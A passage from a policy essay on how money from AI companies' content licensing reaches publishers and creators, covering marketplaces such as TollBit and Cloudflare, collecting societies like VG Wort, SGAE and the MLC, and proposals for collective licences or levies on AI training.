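Several companies now run marketplaces that could include them. TollBit, a start-up, lets a publisher set a price for every 1,000 pages that an AI company's software opens. TollBit's *Rates* states that the publisher receives the full price and the AI company pays a small transaction fee on top. This is a better offer than a commission, but the fee still comes out of what the buyer was willing to spend on content. If the fee were 10 per cent, the buyer would pay $1.10 for each dollar that reached the publisher, a delivered share of 91 per cent.

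Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026) that ProRata takes 50 per cent. She compares a 30 per cent commission to those of Spotify and the Apple and Google app stores, and regards rates at this level as monopoly rents. ProRata's half is harder to judge, because the company also runs the search engine whose advertising revenue it plans to split. Some of that half must pay for the engine, a cost that a marketplace doesn't have if it only passes on requests and payments.

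In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for more than 20 per cent of websites, began letting site owners charge for each visit by an AI company's crawler, the software that copies web pages. A crawler may copy a page once and the AI system may then use it in thousands of answers. At a tenth of a cent per visit, an article copied once and used in 5,000 answers earns a tenth of a cent, but it would earn $5 if the same rate applied to each answer. In September 2026 Cloudflare opened a test version of a scheme that pays by use. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), AI companies report when they have used a publisher's content, and Cloudflare sends the bills and distributes the money.

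Under Cloudflare's pay-per-use scheme, publishers are paid for the uses that buyers report (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*). Cloudflare can count a crawler's visits to the sites it serves, but it cannot see how often an AI system draws on a stored copy. If an AI company reports only 80 per cent of its uses, every publisher's income from that company falls by a fifth, and the delivered share will not reflect the loss. A right to audit buyers' records would address this. According to PPC Land, no prices were public for Cloudflare's first two partners in the scheme.

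All of these marketplaces pay the owner of the website. A reporter's share still depends on her contract.

### When the buyer owns the marketplace

Microsoft opened a marketplace with eight invited publishers, and it also buys content for its own AI products. Radsch argues in *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026) that publishers are in a "double bind" because the companies whose AI products reduce publishers' traffic also control the market where publishers must seek new income. She thinks this can harm publishers even if nobody intends it.

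A marketplace owner that also buys content there gains from lower prices whenever its share of the purchases is larger than its commission rate. Suppose the marketplace charges sellers a 30 per cent commission and its owner makes half of all purchases. If prices fall and buyers pay $10 million less in total for the same content, the owner saves $5 million on its own purchases and loses $3 million in commission, a net gain of $2 million. The owner also learns what rival AI companies pay and chooses which publishers may sell. Barring the owner from buying would remove its incentive to lower prices, but might also remove the marketplace's largest customer.

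Cloudflare has a milder version of the conflict. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by its staff members Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that nearly 80 per cent of leading AI companies are Cloudflare customers, so the company sells services to both sides. The start-ups are more independent for now, but most rely on venture capital, and large technology companies could buy them.

### The case for paying publishers

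Publishers have a strong claim to the money because they paid for the work when nobody knew whether it would earn anything. A newspaper pays its reporter the same salary whether or not anyone reads the story, along with the costs of the editor, the lawyer who checks it, and the archive that keeps it available twenty years later. A book publisher usually cannot recover an advance when a book fails. If only three of its ten books make a profit, those three have to cover the losses on the other seven. If authors took all the new income from successful books while publishers bore all the losses, publishers would offer smaller advances or publish fewer books.

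Many creators would also receive nothing without a publisher to negotiate for them. The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* quotes Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, who thinks the market for training licences is largely limited to prominent news sources and firms with very large collections. Without News Corp, a reporter negotiating alone might get no deal. That justifies a substantial fee for the publisher, but not necessarily the entire payment.

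The licence money may not be a net gain for publishers. AI systems answer questions that people once answered by visiting a news site, so publishers lose advertising and subscription revenue. Weiss and colleagues think licensing is unlikely to replace all of it. A newspaper that lost $10 million in advertising and received $6 million from an AI company would be $4 million worse off. If a rule forced it to give journalists a quarter of the $6 million, it might dismiss some of them to cover the payment.

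Finally, publishers can pass licence income on to creators without recording it as an AI payment. If two publishers want the same new book and each expects to earn $2,500 from licensing it, competition should push the advance up by as much as $2,500. A newspaper with more income can keep reporters it would have dismissed, or raise their pay. The recorded share for creators would then be zero even though they had benefited.

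The argument that competition between publishers will pass licence income on to authors applies better to new books than to old ones. Once an author has sold the rights, no other publisher can bid for them, so the licence income from a novel published in 2005 gives its publisher no reason to pay that author more. Any gain goes to the authors the publisher signs next, and even they may gain little if only one publisher makes an offer or if they do not know what AI companies pay. Similarly, a reporter can bargain over licence income only if she has other job offers or a union and knows how much her employer received.

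### The test from Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada had already passed laws to make large technology platforms pay for news, so they offer some evidence on whether publishers pass the money on. Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* says collective bargaining "has already proven effective" in both countries, but gives no figures. The laws did bring publishers money, but there is less evidence that it reached journalists.

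Australia's law, passed in 2021, lets the government designate a platform, which must then bargain with news publishers. If they cannot agree, an arbitrator chooses one side's final offer. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, signed private deals before the government designated anyone. An Australian Treasury review in 2022 counted more than 30 agreements and found that at least some had helped publishers hire journalists. The public broadcaster, for example, used its payments to hire more than 50 reporters outside the big cities.

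At least one publisher turned platform money into jobs. It is unclear how much of the total went that way, because the contracts are confidential and the law does not require publishers to spend the money on journalism. Commercial publishers could also use it to pay dividends or reduce debt. The jobs also depended on the deals continuing, and Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its agreements.

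Canada's Online News Act of 2023 had mixed effects. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying, so publishers lost the readers who had come from those sites. For an outlet that relied on Facebook, the revenue lost with those readers could exceed its new income under the Act. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, and a non-profit body divides the money according to how many journalists each outlet employs. The public broadcaster can receive at most 7 per cent and other broadcasters at most 30 per cent.

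The headcount rule gives publishers a reason to employ reporters. If it pays an outlet $15,000 per journalist and a new reporter costs $60,000 a year, the outlet recovers a quarter of the cost of each hire and can afford some hires it otherwise could not. But an outlet that keeps the same staff also receives $15,000 for each journalist, and it can spend that money on anything without raising reporters' pay.

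To find out what publishers did with the money, an auditor would have to compare staff numbers and pay before and after the payments began, at outlets that received them and at similar outlets that did not. A scheme that pays publishers for AI training could make this possible at little cost by requiring each publisher to report its number of journalists and total editorial pay for the year before the first payment and every year after.

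## What collecting societies deduct, delay and pay out

When an AI company buys content from a publisher, the author's share depends on a contract she may have signed decades ago. A collecting society can bypass that contract by setting its own allocation rule and paying the author and the publisher separately. It also publishes accounts, so outsiders can trace its payments further than those in a private deal. Those accounts, and the court cases that societies have lost, are the best evidence on how a levy for creators would work.

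### From licence fee to payment

A collecting society first needs a mandate, usually a contract in which authors let it manage certain rights as their trustee. VG Wort, the German society for writers, mainly administers the levy on copying, while authors and publishers keep the right to print and sell the book, according to *Beteiligung des Verlegers an den gesetzlichen Vergütungsansprüchen* (2016), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). Most authors who sign with VG Wort never become voting members.

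The society then sets a tariff, unless the law sets it. It can charge for each use or sell a blanket licence for a flat fee. A flat fee is cheap to collect but can shut out competitors. In 2024 Spain's competition authority fined SGAE, the main Spanish society for composers and other authors, €6.4 million (CNMC, 2024). SGAE had designed its tariffs so that every radio operator and most television operators effectively paid a flat rate. A broadcaster that played less SGAE music saved nothing, so it had little reason to buy licences from anyone else.

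Dividing a flat fee requires data on what people used. Streaming services can report every play, but a small bar reports nothing, so societies often rely on samples. Suppose a radio station plays 100,000 tracks a month and the society checks one in every hundred. A song with 50 plays has a 60 per cent chance of missing the sample, which leaves its writer with nothing. If the sample catches one play, the society pays her as if the song had been played 100 times. The estimate for a hit with 5,000 plays will usually be within about 15 per cent of the true figure. The errors even out across thousands of songs, but not for a writer with only one.

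If a songwriter lives abroad, her royalties pass through both the collecting society where the song is played and the one in her own country, and each deducts a fee. Suppose a Spanish radio station pays €100 for songs by a French composer. The Spanish society, SGAE, charged 16.57 per cent in 2025, according to *SGAE distributed 360 million euros among over 97,000 members in 2025*, published by CISAC, the international federation of authors' societies. That would leave €83.43 to send to France. If the French society then took 10 per cent, the composer would receive €75.09. The EU's 2014 directive on collecting societies forbids a society to deduct anything beyond its management fee from a foreign society's money without that society's consent, so SGAE cannot spend the composer's royalties on a Spanish festival unless the French society agrees.

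### Authors and publishers in Belgium and Germany

Belgium imposes a levy on copying machines to compensate for the copies people make with them. Reprobel, the society that collects it, asked Hewlett-Packard for €49.20 on every multifunction printer, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and the dispute went to court. The Belgian judges asked the EU's Court of Justice several questions, including whether a country could give publishers half of the money, as The IPKat's *The Reprobel decision* (2015) explains.

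EU law lets countries permit this kind of copying only if the holders of the reproduction right receive fair compensation. Publishers are not among the law's initial holders of that right (European Copyright Society, *The Reference to the CJEU in Case C-572/13*, 2015). In *Hewlett-Packard Belgium SPRL v Reprobel SCRL* (2015), the CJEU ruled that a country could not give publishers part of the authors' compensation unless it required them to pass on the benefit to authors, at least indirectly. The International Federation of Reproduction Rights Organisations objected that this contradicted well-established practice, while Reprobel said countries could still create a separate royalty for publishers (IP-Watch, *Publishers Not Entitled To Compensation Under Reprography Exception, EU High Court Rules*, 2015). Belgium created one at the end of 2016.

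In Germany the publisher's share was based on VG Wort's own distribution plan, which authors accepted when they signed up. A copyright reform in 2002 cast doubt on this arrangement. Robert Staats of VG Wort told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that legislators had amended the law from 2008 so that the flat share could continue. An author sued anyway at the end of 2011. Courts in Munich ruled against VG Wort in 2012 and 2013, but a Bundestag paper records that the society kept paying publishers. From 2013 it paid them only on condition that they return the money if it lost the case.

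Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against VG Wort in April 2016, holding that a collecting society is a trustee and may pay only those who have entrusted rights to it. Publishers had entrusted no levy claims of their own, and the court held that making photocopying possible by publishing a book did not entitle them to a share of the levy money. The Berlin lawyer Verweyen (2016) told the Bundestag that the distribution plans of the German societies for music, visual art and sheet music had the same flaw.

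VG Wort demanded about €100 million back from publishers for 2012 to 2015, according to the Bundesregierung's *Verlegerbeteiligung in der Verwertungsgesellschaft WORT* (2017), the government's answer to questions from opposition members. That is about €25 million a year. The case comes close to a natural experiment, because the allocation rule changed while the levy, the society and the books stayed the same. The €25 million is therefore a good estimate of how much levy income authors lost each year under the old rule. It may overstate their total loss, since a publisher that loses levy income can offer smaller advances. Authors did not recover everything, because the claims for earlier years had expired. The government did not know how much publishers had received since 2002.

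VG Wort promised to pay authors the full amount they had missed, even if some publishers failed to repay. It planned to cover any gap from its reserves, starting with late levy income that it had been unable to allocate to individuals. This income was for 2002 to 2007, a different period from the one the missed payments covered.

Authors could also waive part of their claim in favor of their publisher. An author who wants the same publisher to take her next book has a reason to agree, whatever she thinks of the ruling, so VG Wort's members voted for an anonymous procedure. Opposition politicians asked how any waiver could be lawful, because the EU court had ruled in 2012, in a case about a film director, that authors cannot give up this compensation. The government answered that authors were waiving only their claims against VG Wort. In April 2017 the government had no final figures for the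 waivers or the repayments.

Publishers regained access to the money in two steps.

| Period | Publisher's share of German levy money | What the author had to agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Until April 2016 | A flat share set by VG Wort | The society's standard contract |
| From 24 December 2016 | Only with the author's consent | A separate decision, after publication or on registering the work |
| Since June 2021 | Up to a third, unless the society adopts another division | A contract that grants the publisher rights |

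The 2016 rule protected authors by counting their consent only after the book had come out, so a publisher could hardly make consent a condition of accepting the manuscript. The parliamentary research service had warned that presuming consent unless an author objected would take the decision away from authors. After a 2019 EU directive let member states give publishers a share again, the 2021 law removed the separate decision. Authors kept a minimum share of two-thirds, which is better than half, but the society can change this default.

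It is debatable whether the publishers' old share was capture. The court treated the levy as compensation for authors, and on that view an intermediary had steered €25 million a year to a favoured group. The Bundestag disagreed about what was desirable, declaring a week after the ruling that publishers' services justified a share in future.

### Deductions

CISAC reports that SGAE collected €393 million in 2025 and paid out €360 million. The payouts probably include money from earlier years, because a fee of 16.57 per cent would have left only €328 million of the 2025 collections. Dividing payouts by collections gives 92 per cent, which therefore probably overstates the share that reached rightsholders. A fair calculation follows the money collected in a single year until the society has paid it out or given up trying to.

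The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a non-profit created under a 2018 American law, licenses songs to streaming and download services in the United States. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it spent $43.9 million in 2025 and processed $943.5 million in royalties, so its costs were about 4.7 per cent of the royalties. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* requires the streaming services to pay these costs on top of the royalties. The MLC therefore deducts nothing from the royalties.

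SGAE's percentage could be higher without waste, because it has to license broadcasters and venues one by one, while the MLC receives electronic reports from streaming services and does not negotiate royalty rates. If SGAE's fee applied to everything it collected, it came to about €670 for each person it paid. The MLC spent about $590 for each member, though one member may be a publisher with thousands of writers. A levy that pays small sums to many people would therefore have a high percentage cost even if it were well managed.

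Another advantage of charging costs to the payers is that the streaming services have good reason to watch the MLC's budget, because they are few and have a lot at stake. According to the Digital Media Association's *U.S. Copyright Office's Redesignation of the MLC and DLC*, they have paid about $250 million to set up and run the collective. The law also gives their representative a place in the proceedings that set the charge. Authors would seldom watch the budget, since each would save only a few dollars. The drawback is that the services gain nothing when the MLC finds a missing songwriter, so they have a reason to oppose spending on the search.

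### Delay

The British society PRS makes four main payments a year, usually in April, July, October and December. PRS for Music's *Performing Right Society Limited Distribution Rules* explain that the society needs time to collect the money, process usage data and assign royalties to particular works.

The EU directive requires a society to pay within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money, unless it has an objective reason for delay, such as missing reports from users. If the money goes to a sister society, that society has six more months to pay. A fee that a Spanish broadcaster paid in January 2026 could therefore reach a French composer in March 2028 without either society missing a deadline.

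Delay can also hide a deduction. A society that holds €500 million for an average of one year at 3 per cent interest earns €15 million. If it spends that money on salaries, its published fee will look lower, but its members will bear the same cost through late payment. An auditor should therefore add investment income to the fee before comparing societies.

### Royalties without a known owner

Before 2021, American streaming services kept royalties for songs whose owners they could not identify. The 2018 Music Modernization Act let them transfer this money to the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC). In February 2021, 20 services transferred $424.4 million, including more than $163 million from Apple Music and more than $152 million from Spotify, according to Billboard's *MLC Receives Over $424M Unmatched Black Box Streaming Royalties*. Another service's later transfer raised the total to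 about $427 million. The total then fell to $397 million when a panel of judges set the final royalty rates for 2018 to 2020.

By June 2026 the MLC had paid out $236.6 million, or 60 per cent of the revised total. The MLC's *Looking One Year Ahead* explains part of the gap. When the MLC had paid out $229 million, it had matched $317 million to songs in its database. It knew which songs had earned the remaining $88 million, but for most of that money no owner had claimed the share. A scheme that budgets for identifying works but not for finding their owners will still be left with money it cannot pay.

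Some royalties still went unpaid after the MLC took over current royalties. In February 2026 it held $614.9 million in royalties for use since January 2021, or 14.6 per cent of all it had processed, according to its *2025 Annual Royalty Recap*.

| Why the MLC had not paid | Amount | Share of royalties processed |
|---|---|---|
| It had not matched the recording to a song | $328.2 million | 7.8% |
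| It knew the song, but no owner had claimed the share | $260.5 million | 6.2% |
| It had put the money on hold, for example during a dispute | $26.2 million | 0.6% |

Longer searches reduce the unpaid amount, but they find less as they go on. For use in 2021, the unpaid amount fell from $154.5 million in March 2022 to $81.9 million four years later. The MLC points out that fewer than 5 per cent of its unmatched recordings have earned more than $1, and the rest average 5 or 6 cents each.

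About $300 million of the unmatched money must nevertheless belong to the small minority of recordings that have earned more than $1, because even 500 million recordings at 5.5 cents each would account for less than $28 million. The MLC's outreach also suggests that some rightsholders are owed substantial sums. In 2025 it traced more than 220 who had never registered and paid them nearly $4 million, or about $18,000 each.

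From April 2027, the MLC will distribute the royalties it cannot match to other songs that earned royalties in the same month, in proportion to what they earned (The MLC's *Market Share Distributions*). It will do this one month at a time, beginning with January 2021, and will add interest so that the delay does not reduce the total. Undistributed money in the delivered share formula then falls to zero, but the people who wrote the unmatched songs receive nothing, so a measure that counted only unpaid money would wrongly show complete success.

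When a copyright owner, usually a publisher, receives leftover money for a songwriter's works in this distribution, the U.S. Code requires that the songwriter get at least half of it. The rule allows a "payment or credit", so a publisher may be able to set the money against an advance the writer has not yet earned back. Canada relies on contracts instead. CMRRA-SODRAC, a Canadian licensing body, tells publishers that receive market-share payments to pass on the writers' portion according to their publishing agreements, so a writer whose old agreement provides only a small share will get little.

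The EU directive lets a society treat money as undistributable three years after the end of the year in which it was collected, provided the society has taken all necessary steps to find the owners. The members' assembly then decides how to use the money, although a country may restrict the choice, for example by reserving the money for social or cultural purposes. A cultural fund spreads the benefit beyond the highest-earning members, but it also gives the society's managers a pool of money that no identifiable person will ask about.

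### Who writes the rules

The MLC says that ten of its board's fourteen voting members must represent music publishers and four must be songwriters. The board includes executives of Sony, Universal and Warner Chappell, which will receive part of any money that the MLC's staff fail to match. *The First Shot Across the Bow at the MLC’s “Redesignation” Proceeding*, a post on The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for musicians, calls the balance an insult and says that songwriters elsewhere have at least equal representation.

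The MLC has a conflict of interest, but its results do not suggest that it has stopped trying to match royalties. Its match rate for 2021 rose from 83.1 to 93.9 per cent, and it will have held that year's money for about six years, twice the legal minimum. Songwriters also hold half the seats on the committee that advises the board on unclaimed royalties. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) decided in June to keep the MLC in its role.

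VG Wort's members could not be relied on to protect authors either. For years they kept a distribution plan that the courts later found unlawful. Opposition members of the Bundestag complained that fewer than 1 per cent of those entitled to payment could vote on such plans, and that VG Wort had refused to let them read legal opinions costing about €1 million. Publishers voted on the plan for the repayments, which all six of the society's professional groups approved unanimously. The ruling did prompt authors to act, and the number of voting members rose from 401 at the start of 2016 to 835 by May 2017 (Tiefgang, 2017).

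SGAE had a worse failure. Its allocation rule paid well for music that television channels broadcast in the small hours, when hardly anyone was watching. In 2017 Spanish police raided the society over a practice called *la rueda*, "the wheel". Investigators suspected some members of registering cheap compositions, or slight rearrangements of old tunes, which channels then played all night. Broadcasters recovered part of their licence fees through publishing companies that held a share in the music.

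An audit that only checked SGAE's arithmetic would have missed the wheel, because the channels did broadcast the music and the society applied its formula. The fault was in the formula, which rewarded airtime with too little regard for the audience. Members could not easily vote to fix it, because SGAE gave more votes to those who earned more, so members who profited from the wheel also gained influence over the formula. SGAE changed after outside pressure. CISAC suspended it for a year in 2019, and the society adopted new statutes in 2020 and reduced what night-time music could earn.

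### Unequal payouts

SGAE paid recipients an average of about €3,700 each in 2025, but the typical member could have received far less. If a tenth of the recipients received 80 per cent of the money, they would average about €29,600 each and the rest about €820. Royalties tend to be concentrated in this way because audiences are. At the MLC, thousands of recordings earned a few cents each and a handful earned large sums, mostly because of what people chose to play.

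A collecting society that divides money by use will pay unequally even if its managers are fair. An investigator can look for capture by comparing each group's share of the money with its share of the use. If the largest publishers account for 60 per cent of plays and receive 60 per cent of the royalties, the inequality comes from what people listened to. If they receive 70 per cent, the distribution rule or the usage data has moved money towards them.

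The MLC's treatment of leftover royalties may have that effect. It has less than $7 million left for January 2021, and has paid out about $41 million for an average month of that year. Sharing out the leftovers could therefore raise each song's earnings by up to a sixth. A song that earned $12,000 would gain about $2,000, and one that earned $12 would gain $2. This split is probably a poor guess at who is owed the money, because the missing owners are unlikely to resemble the known ones. A large publisher has staff to register its songs, while a self-employed writer may never have heard of the MLC.

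A society can deliberately make payouts more equal by paying a fixed sum for every registered work. Members may then register as many works as they can, even trivial ones, much as participants in the wheel filled night-time television with music. Paying a fixed sum per person avoids that, but the society must then decide who counts as a creator. Neither rule is capture if the members or legislators chose it openly. Either is harder to defend when the people choosing it know in advance that they will gain from it.

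### What societies offer creators

A collecting society may be the only way some creators get paid. An academic who transferred her copyright may receive nothing when her publisher licenses her article, but she still gets her share of the German copying levy because VG Wort pays authors directly. Direct payment also removes a step where money can go missing. In Canada, SODRAC generally pays writers and publishers separately, while a writer whose royalties go through a publisher must rely on that publisher's accounts.

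Societies can also handle small sums cheaply. In 2025 the MLC spent about 84 cents for each song in its database. The administrator of the Anthropic book settlement expected to spend $34 for each claimed work, but that process ran once and needed far more checking by hand. A commercial marketplace for AI content that took 30 per cent would keep more than six times the MLC's percentage, although the MLC has the advantage of a licence created by law.

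Members can vote and inspect the accounts, which no author can do at the publishers that sell to AI companies. American law also lets any copyright owner entitled to payment from the MLC audit it once a year, alone or with others, covering the previous three years. But the owners must pay for the audit even if it proves that the MLC underpaid them, whereas a streaming service must pay for an audit that finds it underpaid the MLC by 10 per cent or more. The right also belongs to copyright owners, so a songwriter whose publisher owns her songs depends on the publisher to use it.

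## Designing a collective licence or levy for AI training

A collective licence or levy for AI training would probably pay creators through collecting societies, so its designers have to decide how far to trust those societies. The designers also have to decide what triggers payment, whether copyright owners can refuse to take part, who is entitled to the money and how to divide it. Each choice moves money between AI companies, publishers and authors.

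Two of the published proposals rely on consent. The Copyright Licensing Agency's *CLA announces development of Generative AI Training Licence* is the first announcement of a British opt-in licence for published text. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) asks the European Commission to help set up voluntary licences in each creative sector. Members passed the non-binding resolution in March by 460 votes to 71, according to the Parliament's summary.

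Four other proposals would make payment compulsory. *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), published in December by a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, proposes a mandatory licence with a central collector. Senftleben's *Win-Win* (2025) proposes a levy on finished AI systems to finance social and cultural funds for creators. Geiger's *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes* (2025) argues that companies should pay authors whenever they use an author's work to train a commercial model. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), published in November by the European policy group Open Future, proposes an EU-wide fund.

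| Proposal | What triggers payment | Can an owner refuse? | Who holds the claim | Who collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright Licensing Agency | An AI company buys a licence | Yes | Publishers and authors who join | The agency |
| European Parliament | An AI company buys a licence | Yes | Rightsholders | Societies in each sector |
| *One Nation One License One Payment* | Commercial use of a trained model | No | Rightsholders | One new central body |
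| Senftleben | Sale of a system that could replace human work | No | Funds for creators | Collecting societies |
| Geiger | Commercial training | Only on limited moral grounds | Authors | Collecting societies |
| Open Future | Commercial supply of a model in the EU | Only by restricting access to the work | Creators and rightsholders | One EU fund, then societies |

### What triggers payment

Training a model involves copying works, so a charge on training fits existing copyright law. It would resemble the copying levies in Belgium and Germany. Geiger notes that levies on private copying raised €1,046 million worldwide in 2018. The weakness of a training charge is that a company could avoid it by training a model in Japan and selling it in France. Japanese law, on the usual reading, lets companies mine copyright works for commercial purposes without permission or payment.

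Senftleben would leave training free and charge companies when they put a finished system on the market. A start-up would owe nothing while experimenting, and every company would pay in the countries where it earned money. The charge would apply to any system whose output could replace human work, which he would test by asking whether the output would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. He also wants the charge to make AI content more expensive, which would help human authors compete even if no company had trained on their books.

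The legal basis for a charge on output is weaker, because a system's output may borrow only ideas and styles, which copyright does not protect. Geiger likens the charge to a fee for using works whose copyright has expired, an idea he thinks may lack broad support. He accepts that a charge on output is easier to apply to models trained outside the EU.

Open Future proposes a percentage levy on the revenue that companies earn in the EU by supplying access to models trained on publicly available content. Researchers would pay nothing, and neither would developers who release open-source models, until somebody supplied the model commercially. India's plan also ties payment to revenue, according to Bot Populi.

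When payment depends on a model's revenue, creators share the commercial risk. GPT-NL, a Dutch project to build a language model from licensed sources, pays its news publishers nothing in advance and promises them half of its licence revenue. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, which favours a levy, predicts that this will be half of "next to nothing" because the model performs poorly. A levy on all commercial models would spread the risk, since the successful ones would make up for the failures.

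The amount a company owes under a revenue levy also depends on how it accounts for its sales. Suppose a software firm earns €500 million a year in the EU from an office suite that includes an AI assistant, and the levy is 2 per cent. If the firm attributes a tenth of that revenue to the model, it pays €1 million. If it attributes half, it pays €5 million. Open Future has not yet settled how to measure use when a company does not sell access to its model separately. Until lawmakers settle this, the largest firms will benefit, because they have the most other products to which they can attribute the revenue.

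### Whether owners can refuse

The Copyright Licensing Agency originally planned to launch its AI training licence in the third quarter of 2025. It is developing the licence with its two members: Publishers' Licensing Services, owned by four publishing trade associations, and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, owned by writers. In March 2026 Publishers' Licensing Services opened the first stage by inviting publishers to opt in. *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*, published by Compare the Cloud, reported that an online store would later supply the texts to AI companies that paid the fee.

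The Copyright Licensing Agency's (CLA) licence covers training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and retrieval, in which a system looks up texts while answering a question. It is designed to work alongside publishers' own deals. Large publishers gain most from this, because they can sell their most valuable titles directly and put the rest into the collective licence. Smaller publishers gain access to a market that many of them cannot yet enter, as Serena Dederding of the CLA told the UK Parliament.

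Voluntary licences have two weaknesses, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). They cover only the people who know about them and choose to join, and small independent creators often lack the time or knowledge to join. Collecting societies also have little bargaining power over AI companies that can deal directly with the big suppliers. The Swedish music society STIM began offering an AI licence in September 2025, but a questionnaire for EU governments that year found such licences were still rare. After the fair use ruling in the Anthropic case, an American AI company may also decide it needs no licence.

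The European Parliament insisted in its resolution that rightsholders stay free to decide whether to license and at what price. In a passage about compensation for past training, it opposed a global licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment. The freedom to refuse is valuable to News Corp, because an AI company will pay to avoid losing News Corp's archive, but of little value to a single blogger, because the company loses nothing if one blogger refuses.

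Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, asked India's committee for a law that would let companies train for free on any work whose owner had not opted out. The Business Software Alliance also asked for a copyright exception. The news agency ANI, the Indian Music Industry and an association of broadcasters wanted voluntary licences. Most of the committee opposed Nasscom's plan, objecting in *One Nation One License One Payment* that owners who fail to opt out are paid nothing and that small creators find it hardest to opt out.

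The committee chose a compromise that gave neither side what it had asked for. According to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, developers would receive a blanket licence to train on any work they had accessed lawfully, and owners would have a right to payment but could not withhold their works. Large rightsholders would lose their bargaining power. Small creators would gain because the licence would cover their work automatically, though they would still have to claim the money.

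The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, is also an obstacle to a compulsory licence. It allows exceptions to copyright only in certain special cases that do not conflict with normal sales of the work or unreasonably harm the author's interests. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* argues that a licence narrow enough to pass this test would give AI developers little certainty, while one broad enough to be useful might fail it. Paying authors helps meet the requirement not to harm them unreasonably, but it does not restore their power to keep their work out of systems they find objectionable. Geiger would therefore let authors keep a limited right to object on moral grounds, for instance to discriminatory uses.

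EU law now gives rightsholders the right to opt out of AI training. Open Future would replace that right with control over access. Anything behind a paywall would stay outside the scheme, and its owner could still license it separately. This suits a newspaper with subscribers but not an illustrator who has to show her work publicly to find clients.

Another solution is extended collective licensing, in which the law extends a collecting society's licence to rightsholders who never joined. The buyer gets a nearly complete catalogue, and rightsholders can usually still withdraw. The European Parliament suggested a similar scheme for the press, in which a society would be presumed to act for every rightsholder who had not chosen to license individually. The difficulty then becomes finding the non-members who are owed money, rather than collecting it.

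### Which AI companies support a levy

Open Future consulted two European developers, the language-model maker Mistral and the image-generator maker Black Forest Labs. Mistral had called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. The consultation does not mean that either company endorses the fund, and Open Future takes sole responsibility for it.

European developers have an interest in a levy that replaces opt-outs, because they could train on the public web without checking millions of reservations. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* suggests that their foreign competitors already train this way. Larger American rivals would pay the same percentage and so provide most of the money. *GPT-NL respects copyright* also reports that rightsholders have so far opposed levies, because a levy takes away their right to refuse.

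### Who holds the claim

The British and Indian licences would both pay according to copyright ownership, so an author's share would depend on her contract or on a split that the collecting body adopts. The Copyright Licensing Agency's description of its licence does not specify a split between authors and publishers, and refers each group to its own society for information.

Elena Izyumenko, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, criticised this way of paying in a paper posted in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports her central point that people defend payment for AI training in the name of creators' human rights, although creators may get "little or nothing" from it. Publishers, record labels and film studios often hold the copyright, so strengthening it may benefit them without raising creators'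 pay.

Izyumenko's argument rests on the difference between two rights. A 1966 United Nations treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, protects people's interests in works they created. The fundamental right to intellectual property, which the European Parliament invoked in its resolution, protects whoever owns the copyright. Merging the two would turn any payment to a record label into a human right. As an example of this reasoning, she cites the Canadian Copyright Institute, which told the World Intellectual Property Organization in 2020 that copyright is a human right. She agrees that creators should share in the value that AI companies derive from their work, but asks what their human rights require beyond securing revenue for the companies that own the copyright.

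Rijo reports that she also found weaknesses in two remedies, a general AI levy for culture and a residual right, which is a claim to payment that a creator keeps after selling the copyright. Judged by the treaty, a general levy falls short because it can finance festivals and museums without paying the people whose works trained the model. A residual right belongs to authors, but it may bring them only small sums, and they still depend on a collecting society to find them and on an allocation rule to value their work.

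Publishers can reply that stronger copyright increases total revenue, and that authors share in it through their contracts. But Senftleben and Izyumenko found that in streaming, where industry rightsholders control access to films and music, creators often do not benefit from the growing revenue. Geiger offers a better reply, relying on the same treaty provision to argue for a payment that benefits authors only. Izyumenko's objection therefore applies to paying whoever owns the copyright, but not to using human rights as a reason to pay the author.

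Authors can keep such a payment when they bargain with publishers only if the law makes it unwaivable, meaning that they cannot sign it away. Otherwise a publisher could add a transfer of the claim to its standard contract, and most authors would sign. Geiger models his payment on compensation for private copying, which the EU's Court of Justice has held that authors cannot waive. He also suggests mandatory collective management, under which only a collecting society may claim the money. This would prevent publishers from collecting the payment for authors and keeping part of it.

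An unwaivable claim helps authors with old contracts more than those about to sign new ones. Suppose a novel earns €100 a year in AI income and the contract gives the author €25. A law giving her an unwaivable right to half raises her share to €50. If she sold the novel in 2005, the publisher cannot renegotiate the contract and she keeps the gain. If she is selling it now, the publisher knows it will lose €25 a year and can offer a smaller advance. She may still prefer the claim, because her payments rise if the income turns out larger than either side expected.

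Open Future proposes an unwaivable claim and a guaranteed share for authors and performers, with the rest of the creative sector's money going to other rightsholders. It has not yet said how large that share should be. According to Infojustice, existing European schemes of this type sometimes split the money equally between authors and producers. An unwaivable claim protects authors and performers very little if their share is unspecified, so the law should set the percentage.

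### Who collects

India's committee wants one collector, a non-profit called the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. AI developers would gain from a single licence and a single payment. The rightsholder associations that formed the collective would also gain, because they would control its decisions unless the law reserved seats for creators.

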